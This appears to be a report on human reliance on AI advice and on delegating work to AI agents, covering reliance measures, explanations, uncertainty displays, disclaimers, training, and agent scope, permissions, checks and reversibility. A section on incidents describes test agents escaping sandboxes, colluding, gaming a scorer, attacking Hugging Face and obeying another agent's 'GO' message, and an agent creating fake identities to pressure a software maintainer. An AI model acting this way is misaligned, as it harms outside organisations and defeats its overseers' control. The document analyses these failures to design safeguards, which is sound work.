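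The small samples also make these results uncertain. The trainee's relative self-reliance comes from only 20 contracts, so at 95 per cent confidence her true rate of holding firm could be from about 36 to 81 per cent. The tool was right about 13 of the 30 disputed custom contracts, but its true rate there could be as high as 63 per cent. If it were above 50 per cent, her best policy would be to follow the tool in every disagreement, so the 2 points she appeared to lose might not be a real loss.

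More accurate tools make this harder because they give people fewer wrong answers to resist. The office can save some work by having its senior lawyers check only the contracts on which the trainee and the tool first disagreed, since both of Schemmer and colleagues' scores exclude the rest. But the office would then miss the ten mistakes that the trainee and the tool shared.

The framework also assumes that the person forms her own view, consults the AI and adopts one of the two answers. This suits yes-or-no questions better than numerical estimates. If the trainee thinks a clause will cost £10,000 and the tool estimates £20,000, she may settle on £14,000, which matches neither answer. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition would need to be extended to cover such cases.

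### When no answer is correct

All of these measures require someone to know the correct answer. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that researchers have applied them to many decisions that have no correct answer. The paper mainly criticizes the goal of calibrated trust, but the criticism also applies to reliance because researchers usually measure both by whether people follow advice.

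In one hypothetical case, a hiker reaches a fork in a foggy trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. The usual measures would count this as appropriate reliance because the advice was correct. But she might have done better to wait, turn back or ask an experienced hiker.

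Benk and Sokol distinguish "small worlds", where people can list the options and their possible consequences, from "large worlds", where they can't. Reading a contract for a harmful clause is close to a small-world problem, while deciding whether to start a business with someone is a large-world one. They note that Leonard Savage, whose work underlies modern decision theory, thought it ridiculous to apply the theory to large worlds.

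They identify three assumptions behind calibrated trust that can fail in a large world:

- There is a correct answer. Senior lawyers can agree that a clause is harmful, but perhaps not that a client should sign. Park and colleagues make a similar point about personal and moral advice.
- The standard stays the same. A client who wants a cautious partner may, after weeks of advice that stresses speed, come to want a quick deal. If the office then asks whether the tool served his goals, the tool has helped to set the standard by which he judges it.
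- The options are fixed. A tool that recommends signing or refusing may distract the client from renegotiating.

Benk and Sokol also distinguish levels of decision. The lowest is choosing a course of action. The next is choosing how to decide, which could mean following an AI, using rules or routines, or taking small, reversible steps. Above both is deciding what the goals and options are. Someone can rely on an AI perfectly at the lowest level and still overlook a serious mistake at a higher one.

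They argue that defining reliance more exactly is not enough. In their view, Guo and colleagues' framework works only after someone has settled the options and goals, which is often the hardest part of the decision.

Decision theorists have a good answer to part of this. The hiking tool may have used the wrong score, since it measured distance and the hiker cared about safety. Guo and colleagues' method could count injuries in the score and compare the paths over many hikes. A single accident also doesn't show that a decision was bad, since a sensible choice can turn out badly.

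Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline make the more general case in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024). (Hullman and Hartline also worked on Guo and colleagues' framework.) They argue that researchers can evaluate people's decisions only if they can identify the correct answer for each situation in the study. A researcher who says that people relied on an AI "too much" must be able to say how much would have been right. Without that standard, researchers can describe what people did but can't judge whether it was a mistake.

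Benk and Sokol object that this excludes the decisions that matter most. That is a real limitation, but an error rate isn't meaningful just because the decision is important. They propose judging the process instead, by asking whether the person's goals shaped the decision and whether she chose a suitable way to make it. They admit this is difficult, partly because people find it absurd to call a decision successful when it ended in a head injury. They don't yet offer a measure that could replace the ones they criticise.

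Their objection does limit where the measures apply, and this matters more as people use AI for open-ended work. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly studied tasks with fixed answers, while generative AI often produces text that has no single correct version. A study of how well people spot fake hotel reviews is therefore weak evidence about whether they rely sensibly on a chatbot's career advice.

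Many large decisions contain smaller questions whose answers can be checked. When a client asks whether to sign a contract, the office can check whether the tool found the harmful clauses and whether the trainee was right to accept what it found. For the decision to sign, the office could ask the client to write down his goals and at least one alternative before he sees the tool's recommendation, then compare them with what he says afterwards. If his goals have changed, he can consider whether he learned something or was merely persuaded by the tool. The office should not report a rate of over-reliance for that decision, because nobody knows what the right rate would be.

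## Helping people rely on AI at the right times

With the tool's help, the contract office's trainee was right about 85 per cent of contracts, the same as the tool alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but slightly worse than the stronger partner alone.

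They report differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. If trainees' test scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.23 is a gap of 2.3 points. The pairs beat people alone by 0.64 but scored 0.23 below the stronger partner alone. The shortfall depended on the task and on which partner was stronger.

| Experiments | Pair compared with the stronger partner (g) | 95 per cent interval |
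|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

One research team used the same experimental design for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and people working with the AI 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people working with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

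The gain on creative tasks is less certain, since it comes from only 34 results and could be zero. The comparison with the stronger partner is also a strict test, because an office often doesn't know in advance which partner is stronger.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract their results. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the stronger partner alone (by 0.35). Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and removing eight outliers reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

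The two analyses reached different conclusions about which designs help. In the 2024 analysis, explanations, displays of the AI's confidence and dividing the work made no significant difference, although only three experiments had assigned parts of a task to each partner in advance. In the 2026 analysis, AI helped people more when it gave explanations or when people and AI divided the work. The newer analysis has much more data, but it tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and it describes these results as exploratory. Individual experiments show more clearly what each design does.

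### Explanations

Explanations of the AI's advice didn't improve results in early experiments, including the law school one by Bansal and colleagues (2021). An explanation should help people reject bad advice by exposing its faulty reasoning. But according to Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), explanations in such experiments made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, even when humans had written them.

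In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. Checking an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so many people accept the answer. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In the first study, explanations made no difference on easy mazes but reduced over-reliance on harder ones. Over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to check and when a correct answer earned more money.

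The same reasoning applies to the contract office. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 in every 100 of the tool's warnings about harmful clauses are false, and that acting on a false warning costs £500. Checking every warning would then save £10 per warning on average. That doesn't justify rereading the whole contract, which costs £40, but it does justify reading a clause the tool quotes, which costs £2. If a false warning cost £5,000, the average saving would be £100, and even rereading the whole contract would be worthwhile. When the tool reports that a contract is clean, there is no quoted clause to check, so finding a clause it missed still means reading everything.

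An explanation can make an AI's answer easier to understand without helping people check it. In a study with 274 people, Casolin and colleagues compared explanations that highlighted important features, explanations that gave similar examples, and explanations that did both. None improved reliance compared with the AI's advice alone. Explanations that included examples increased reliance on wrong advice, although they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret. Earlier work discussed in the paper suggests that people may treat good examples as a sign that the AI is trustworthy, without using them to check its answer.

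### Confidence and uncertainty displays

If people knew how confident an AI was in each answer, they could focus on checking the doubtful ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimate models' accuracy and struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones. In experiments with 301 people, participants who read the models' standard explanations rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one in about 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers were higher for the right answer in 75 to 78 per cent of pairs, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers to trust.

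Wording that matched the model's confidence narrowed this gap, but the researchers estimated the effect using only the cases where wording and confidence happened to match. They did not test a system that chose its words to reflect its confidence. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are also old by now.

Judging the AI more accurately did not lead people to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people gave the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model's answers to those questions were right in 39 per cent. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge the questions required, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one.

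Another option is to highlight the uncertain parts of an answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this as one of three changes to GPT-4o's advice. Before and after seeing the advice, 400 online workers answered two law school reasoning questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. On the law questions, the researchers made the advice wrong half the time.

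Red highlighting marked words the model had given a probability below about 37 per cent, and pink marked other words below about 61 per cent. On the law questions, people who saw the highlighting resisted wrong advice 62 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for those who saw plain advice. But they accepted correct advice less often (52 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent), though that difference could be due to chance. They also took longer and rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

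One weakness of this method is that it can highlight a word when the model is uncertain only about the wording, not the claim. For example, the model might assign similar probabilities to "big" and "large", and the highlighting would then warn the reader unnecessarily.

### Sources

A source can make an answer easier to check, but only if it leads straight to the evidence. If the pharmacy's tool gives a dose and links to the relevant line of the prescribing guide, a pharmacist can check it in seconds. If it links to the whole guide, checking might take ten minutes, so on Vasconcelos and colleagues' account she would probably not bother. She might still find the answer more convincing because it has a link.

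Bo and colleagues cite research in which people searched for information as efficiently with a language model as with a search engine, but were worse at spotting errors. This is only indirect evidence for showing sources, because the two tools differ in many other ways. The pharmacy could record how often staff open the links and plant a few that don't support the answer. If nobody notices the planted links, the sources are making staff more confident without getting them to check the answers.

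### Asking for the person's answer first

People who see the AI's answer first may anchor on it and stop thinking. Designers can prevent this with cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can use the advice. For example, people might have to give their own answer first, or wait before they see an explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing on a task in which the AI's explanations listed the ingredients in a photographed meal. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants accepted less of the AI's wrong advice but also less of its correct advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an office that chose a design by asking staff which they preferred might pick the wrong one.

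Bo and colleagues tested a related idea by removing the final answer from the advice, so that people had to work it out from the reasoning. For the jars, this meant doing the last calculation themselves. If any move towards the AI's estimate counts as reliance, these people resisted bad advice 43 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for people who saw the full advice. But they used good advice only 67 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent. They also spent almost twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first answer. Some people apparently ignored the advice because they didn't want to do the calculation.

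Asking people for their own answer before they see the tool's can also cancel the savings that justified buying it. If the contract office's staff must read every contract first, the office still pays the full £40 for each reading. The office could reserve this step for its most valuable contracts and a small sample of the others, which would also provide the data for measuring reliance.

### Second opinions

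A second opinion helps if the second adviser makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two contract-reading tools each miss 10 harmful clauses in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about one of the 100. If both misread the same unusual wording, they might both miss eight, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

*AutoAnalysis* used a second opinion to check its work. OpenAI models selected the papers and extracted the results, and a model from Anthropic rechecked random samples of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90 per cent of the original decisions about abstracts and 83 per cent of those about full papers. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different companies may still make similar mistakes, so agreement does not prove accuracy. The main drawback of a second opinion is that someone has to settle the disagreements.

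An AI can also give a second opinion on a human expert's advice. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) had 157 people plan their courses with a simulated academic adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. The adviser then corrected the error alone, asked an AI to check the schedule, or was interrupted by an AI that monitored the conversation. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

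When advisers made a mistake, people trusted them less and were less willing to use them again. The AI gained no trust by catching the mistake, and its involvement did not significantly reduce the damage to the adviser's standing. People may have been reasonable not to trust the AI more, since this was one short encounter and a single catch is weak evidence that an AI is reliable. But the result suggests a problem for employers, because advisers may avoid using a checker that makes them look careless if clients see every correction. The contract office could run the check before a lawyer speaks to the client, and keep a record of the corrections so that managers can still learn from them.

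### Disclosing limits

A disclaimer is the easiest way to disclose limits. Bo and colleagues tested one that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". On the law questions, people who saw it accepted correct advice 71 per cent of the time and resisted wrong advice 56 per cent of the time, compared with 66 and 44 per cent for plain advice. It was the only one of the three changes that significantly improved the balance between accepting correct advice and resisting wrong advice, and it added little time.

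The result is still a weak reason to rely on disclaimers. The improvement was barely significant, it did not appear in the jar task, and final accuracy on the law questions did not differ significantly between the groups. People may also stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer, as operators do with repeated false alarms.

A more specific warning can show people how a system fails. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Beforehand, one group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion. Other groups saw confident examples, unconfident examples, one of each, or none.

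People who saw the warning rated individual cases differently from those who saw no examples. The warning had no clear effect on overall trust in the system once the researchers accounted for differences between the groups. The researchers describe the effect on individual ratings as reliable in the paper's abstract but call the differences inconsistent in its discussion. They also measured only the trust people reported, not whether people would have followed the advice.

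Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they received beforehand. The set of 15 cases explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well people's trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, and the introduction added about 3 per cent. But part of the 31 per cent probably comes from how the match is calculated. If everyone gives a trust rating of 70 per cent, people who saw an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time will look perfectly calibrated, and people who saw one that was right 90 per cent of the time will look 20 points off, even though neither group adjusted its trust to the AI's performance. The set of cases explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the ratings themselves.

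### Training

Training can teach people which cases an AI handles well, but practice alone may not be enough. Ventura and colleagues found no sign that people's trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants never found out the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

Feedback doesn't guarantee good judgement either. For *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024), Love, Gronau and colleagues asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display. Participants saw a machine's estimate, revised their own, and then learned the true answer. Some gave the machine's estimate more weight when it was far from their own and others gave it less, but the most common approach was to average the two.

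Averaging works well when both estimates are about equally good. Suppose instead that the trainee's estimates of what a clause will cost are typically wrong by £8,000 and the tool's by £2,000, and that their errors are independent. The average will typically be wrong by about £4,100, which is about half her error but twice the tool's.

Love and colleagues used displays that were all much alike, so participants may have had little to learn about when the machine was better. Contracts vary more, so the office could show the trainee her past disagreements with the tool, sorted by type, to help her see how much better it is at standard contracts than at custom ones. She could then practise on new contracts and see the correct answer after each one. The main drawback is that this takes senior lawyers' time, and the office would need to repeat the training after any update that changes the tool's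 mistakes.

### Why the results conflict

Raees and Papangelis found that attempts to improve appropriate reliance helped in seven of the experiments they reviewed, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. The results differ partly because explanations take longer to check in some tasks than in others. For example, an explanation may be quick to verify in a maze but slow to verify in a legal text.

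The stakes also differ. Bo and colleagues' participants could earn a bonus of at most 26 cents, and earned 7 cents on average. A lawyer who could lose a client has far more reason to check the AI's answers, though she may also have less time.

Expertise affects whether people can use a warning that an answer is doubtful. An expert can work out a better answer, but Steyvers and colleagues' participants mostly couldn't. This makes it risky to apply results from online workers to professionals. In the 2026 analysis, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on novices.

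Another cause is how often the AI is wrong. Researchers often make the advice wrong half the time to observe both kinds of mistake, but an office would be unlikely to buy a tool that is wrong that often. The table applies the rates from Bo and colleagues' law questions to 100 hypothetical disagreements in which either the person or the AI is right.

| Form of the advice | Accept correct advice | Resist wrong advice | Right answers if the AI is right in 50 of 100 | Right answers if the AI is right in 80 of 100 |
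|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55 | 62 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64 | 68 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57 | 54 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% | 61 | 59 |

When the AI is right in half the disagreements, all three changes help. When it is right in 80% of them, highlighting and removing the answer both do harm, because people reject too much correct advice. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a better AI, and several differences in the rates could be due to chance. But it shows how a design that succeeds in an experiment can fail in an office where the AI is right more often.

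### Choosing by type of task

The evidence is too mixed to support one design for every job. These are reasonable starting points:

| Type of task | What to try first | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is easy to check once someone points to the evidence, such as a warning about a clause | Quote the passage, or link directly to it | It doesn't reveal what the AI missed |
| The AI is better than the user, who can't judge its answers, such as a new pharmacy assistant checking combinations of medicines | Follow the AI by default, and send its low-confidence answers to a specialist | The specialist's time, and mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence |
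| The user is better than the AI, such as a senior lawyer reading a custom contract | Show the advice and let the user decide | Time spent on advice that she rarely needs |
| The decision is rare and a mistake would be serious | Ask for the user's answer first, then get a second opinion from an independent source | It can take longer than working without AI |
| The answer is a number, such as the cost of a clause | Show how far the AI's and the user's past estimates were from the truth | Someone has to keep the records |
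| The task is to write or design something | Divide the work, for example by letting the AI draft and the person set the aims and edit | The evidence for a gain is weak, and editing takes time |

An office can test its choice before adopting it for everyone by giving half its staff the tool's plain answers and the other half answers with quoted clauses. It can then compare how long each group takes per contract and how often each accepts correct and wrong advice. If the group with quotations rejects more of both kinds of advice, by the same amount, the quotations have made staff warier but no better at spotting mistakes.

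## Delegating work to AI partners and agents

The contract office's tool gives advice that a lawyer can follow or reject, whereas an agent can use tools to carry out a series of actions itself. Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent compares each invoice with the order and delivery note, emails the supplier about any difference, and sends the money. By the time the accounts manager notices a mistake, the payment may already have gone out, so she has to decide in advance what the agent may do and how.

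### What partnership adds to advice

*Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* describes a human-AI team as at least one person and one AI agent who work towards a shared goal, have distinct roles and depend on each other in some way. The shared goal is easy to misstate. The wholesaler wants to pay only what it owes, but if the manager tells the agent to clear the queue of invoices, the agent could do so by paying all of them, including the fraudulent ones.

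Teams usually divide work by ability. According to Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings, in *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships* (2021), machines typically get the repetitive and data-heavy tasks, while people set goals and handle unforeseen situations. People and machines also have to be able to predict each other's actions. If a manager pays an urgent invoice herself and the AI agent handling invoices has no record of it, the supplier gets paid twice. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, cite a review by Thomas O'Neill and colleagues that includes this predictability in its definition of a team. Under that definition, the machine conveys what it intends to do, and both sides develop a shared understanding of the task.

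A partner can also act on its own initiative. Ramchurn and colleagues imagine drones in a disaster zone that change their route, suggest that the ground team move, or refuse a path and explain why. They also imagine a home energy agent that switches the household to a cheaper, greener tariff without asking, though the residents can object or take over the decision. Such initiative saves people work but also lets the agent do things nobody asked for.

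Ramchurn and colleagues call a partnership trustworthy by design if its members can rely on each other, organise themselves to use each other's strengths, and "be held accountable for their actions". A machine can be held accountable only in the sense that people can trace its actions to it.

Berretta and colleagues found that most of the research they reviewed used words such as "teammate" and "partner" without defining them, so they wrote their own definition, which requires trust within the team. This requirement is odd, because a team can work well while its human members watch the AI closely. The US National Academies, which they also cite, ask only that people can establish an appropriate relationship of trust. The Academies add that people must be able to anticipate the AI's behaviour, make accurate decisions with its output, and control it.

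### Tool or teammate

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the idea of AI teammates. Like Ryan, he believes that computers can't take responsibility, so he wants designers to build powerful tools that people control. Automation need not reduce that control. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses what to photograph and when. On this view, the word "teammate" leads people to expect human judgement from software and to blame it for its makers' mistakes.

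One reply is that people often can't exercise the control they formally have. Ramchurn and colleagues point out that people may lack the time or ability to understand what a machine is about to do. They cite drivers of self-driving cars who missed emergency alerts because they were sleeping or watching videos. They add that when many machines and people interact, the behavior of the whole system can be hard to predict, even if each machine is simple. Another reply, from Berretta and colleagues, is that employees may accept an AI more readily if they see it as a teammate. This is a poor reason, since it would increase acceptance of a bad agent just as much.

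Shneiderman is right about responsibility, but the comparison with a camera is misleading because an agent can choose how to pursue its goal, and might choose an illegal way. Ranjit Singh and Samir Passi call this freedom "delegated discretion". Someone who grants it has to plan for handovers, questions and refusals, much as a manager does with a new employee, so research on teams is useful here even if the agent is only a tool.

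### Agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. Some agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

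The trouble seems to have started with impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they worked. Most had already got the required answer by cheating, but their messages show that they expected the scorer to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their results.

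The agents had enough information to recognise that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and carried on. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". A buyer who had seen only the refusals would have been very reassured, without knowing that another agent had carried on.

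Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the same inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they worked hard to deceive the scorer. The attack therefore looks more like extreme persistence than hostility, but Hugging Face still had to deal with an intrusion.

OpenAI had switched off or left out many of its product safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. It also believes its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims come from tests OpenAI ran after the event, when it had already improved its monitoring with hindsight. METR could not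 check them because the effectiveness of the safeguards was outside the agreed scope of its inquiry.

People also missed chances to stop the agents. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) therefore objects to the common description of the agents as "going rogue", because it treats their autonomy as the cause and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions they ran in. The objection is fair, since OpenAI chose the tasks, the safeguards and the access, and kept running evaluations after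 the first signs of trouble.

### The UK government's test

A second incident, at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes it harder to attribute the first to one company's bad luck. AISI reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, with 19 such actions in total. At that rate, someone who ran the challenge only eight times would have about an even chance of seeing no unsanctioned action.

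According to SecurityBrief UK, one agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake online identities and pressured the person who had to approve the code, who rejected it. This agent tried to deceive people, so the more comforting finding from the Hugging Face inquiry does not hold everywhere. AISI had set up some runs wrongly, which may have made the task harder, but concluded that this did not fully explain the behaviour.

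AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), says that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no harm from them. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in versions that customers can't buy. AISI asks for "caution and nuance" in interpreting the incident.

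Both cases show that capable agents can treat a limit as an obstacle to get around when their task is blocked. Neither gives a failure rate for the wholesaler's agent, which would have more safeguards and a much more routine job. But blocked tasks are common in ordinary offices too. An agent told to pay every invoice by Friday would face a small version of the same problem if one invoice referred to an order that nobody could find.

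### Delegated work that succeeded

Routine successes seldom make the news, so incidents alone give an overly negative impression. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised study in which people and an AI together screened cancer patients' records for clinical trials. These teams were as accurate as people who read the records by hand, and much faster. The same paper cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care. Clinicians generally did better with AI, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other.

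Ramchurn and colleagues describe an experiment in which a scheduling agent replaced the leader of a human team. When the agent let several team members choose the actions they preferred, the team as a whole could choose poorly, because the agent did not understand people's constraints and often could not warn them of the consequences. The best results came when one person worked full-time as a mediator between the agent and the others, a role that simply replacing the leader would have eliminated. This arrangement also outperformed an all-human team.

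In METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, three researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". People set the questions, and merged two categories of cheating when the AI classifier could not reliably tell them apart. They also went back to OpenAI's offices twice, and on the last visit learned that a term they had taken for the phase of a project was an agent's name. The agents made it possible to cover so much material in the time, but that mistake might have reached the final report if people had not followed up.

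In all of these cases, people defined the task and stayed involved, so the cases support delegation with supervision but are weak evidence that an agent would do as well alone.

### Scope and permissions

The accounts manager must decide what authority the agent has, what access it gets, what someone must check, when it must ask, how to undo its actions, and when to widen its scope. The order matters because she can't choose sensible access until she knows the agent's authority, or sensible checks until she knows what that access allows.

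A contract for a tool that only gives advice can state the result and the conditions. An agent also chooses its methods, so the scope has to cover those too. SC Media's *Seven controls enterprise teams need in place*, a commentary for security managers, recommends specifying the task, the permitted methods, the prohibited outcomes, the systems that are off limits and the organisational boundaries. The wholesaler might write that the agent may pay invoices of up to $5,000 from suppliers already on its list, provided each invoice matches an order and a delivery note. The agent may email only those suppliers' accounts departments and may never change a supplier's bank details. The document should also name the employee who answers for the agent's work.

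Written limits are only instructions, and instructions were not enough for the agents in July. Permissions have to enforce the limits from outside the model, as SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* argues. The agent should have its own login, restricted to its task and, if possible, to a set period. The bank or the firm's payment software should refuse any transfer that is above $5,000 or goes to an account not on the list, whatever reason the agent gives.

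It is useful to ask what is the most harm the agent could do if it ignored every instruction. The answer may be surprising, because access often allows more than its purpose requires. OpenAI's agents exchanged their messages through a service provided only for installing software. If the wholesaler's agent can read all of the firm's email to find invoices, it can also read the staff's medical notes.

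### How much to check

Small failure rates add up over a long job. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to close the month's accounts, it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that it gets all 50 right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, it would have to get each step right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

Real errors are seldom independent. An agent that misreads the date format may get 20 steps wrong at once and do everything else perfectly. More of its jobs will then be free of mistakes than calculated. Fewer jobs will be free of mistakes if one mistake makes the next more likely. Agents that communicate can also spread a mistake between them, as happened with the "GO" message.

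Suppose a clerk checks each step, and catches and corrects 80 per cent of the errors. The failure rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and about 90 per cent of jobs end correctly. A single check at the end, if it also caught 80 per cent of the faulty jobs, would leave about 8 per cent of jobs wrong and unnoticed, and would take a fraction of the effort. But the clerk would have to send about three jobs in ten back for correction, and she couldn't take back an email that the agent had sent at step 12.

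Whether a check is worth its cost depends on the failure rate, the share of failures it detects, and the loss it prevents:

failure rate × detection rate × loss > cost of the check

If 2 per cent of the agent's payments are wrong, each wrong payment loses $5,000, and a check catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones, then checking a payment saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000, or $80. A check that costs $50 is therefore worthwhile. If the agent improves and only 1 per cent of its payments are wrong, the saving falls to $40, which is less than the check costs. The check breaks even when 1.25 per cent of payments are wrong.

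The manager will rarely know the rate that precisely. If she finds three wrong payments among 300, her best estimate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. She could sensibly keep checking until she has more data, or check only the payments most likely to be wrong, such as the first one to each supplier.

### When the agent must ask

An agent that asks about everything saves no time, and staff who get 40 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask for a person's input when the expected benefit outweighs the mental effort required. Suppose an invoice is $200 higher than the order, one in ten such differences is an overcharge, and a question takes $5 of a clerk's time. Asking recovers $20 on average, which is more than the $5, so the agent should ask. If the difference is only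 50 cents, asking recovers 5 cents on average, so the agent should pay the invoice without asking.

That rule leaves the judgement to the agent, which is acceptable for small sums but not for actions outside the scope, because the agents in July recognised the limit and went past it. The software should hold those actions until a named employee approves them. A message from another agent, or a line in a supplier's email saying the manager has agreed, should never count as approval.

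The agent also needs an acceptable way to fail. OpenAI now trains its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken or impossible, and rewards them for recognising such tasks. Similarly, the wholesaler's instructions can treat "I could not match this invoice" as a normal result. If the manager counts unmatched invoices as failures in the agent's monthly score, the agent may well stop reporting them, even when it cannot find a match.

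### Undoing the agent's actions

The formula for checks assumes that losses average out over many payments, but an irreversible harm may be too large for that. Suppose each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting the only copy of the firm's records, which would cost the firm $400,000. A check that detects 80 per cent of such mistakes saves $32 on average, so by the formula a $50 check is a waste of money. But if the agent takes 5,000 actions a year without the check, the chance of losing the records within a year is about 39 per cent. If that loss would bankrupt the firm, later savings on checks can't make up for it.

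The manager has other reasons not to trust the average. By the same rule as for the pharmacy's tool, she would need about 30,000 actions without a deletion before she could rely on the deletion rate being as low as 1 in 10,000. Some losses, such as a death or the publication of medical notes, can't be adequately priced, and they may fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Detecting a mistake is also useless if the harm has already happened.

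Checking all 5,000 actions would cost $250,000 a year and still miss a fifth of the dangerous ones. It is far cheaper to keep a daily copy of the records where the agent can't reach it, so that the harm can be reversed, or to remove the agent's permission to delete anything. The wholesaler can also hold each payment for 24 hours before sending it. A person should approve every action that can't be made reversible, even if checking doesn't seem worthwhile on average.

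Undoing an agent's actions requires a record of them. Ramchurn and colleagues recommend tracking which person or machine produced each piece of data and each decision, but warn that in large systems the record soon becomes too big to analyse. The wholesaler should therefore practise, for example by picking a day at random and timing how long its staff take to list every payment and email the agent sent and to reverse the ones they can.

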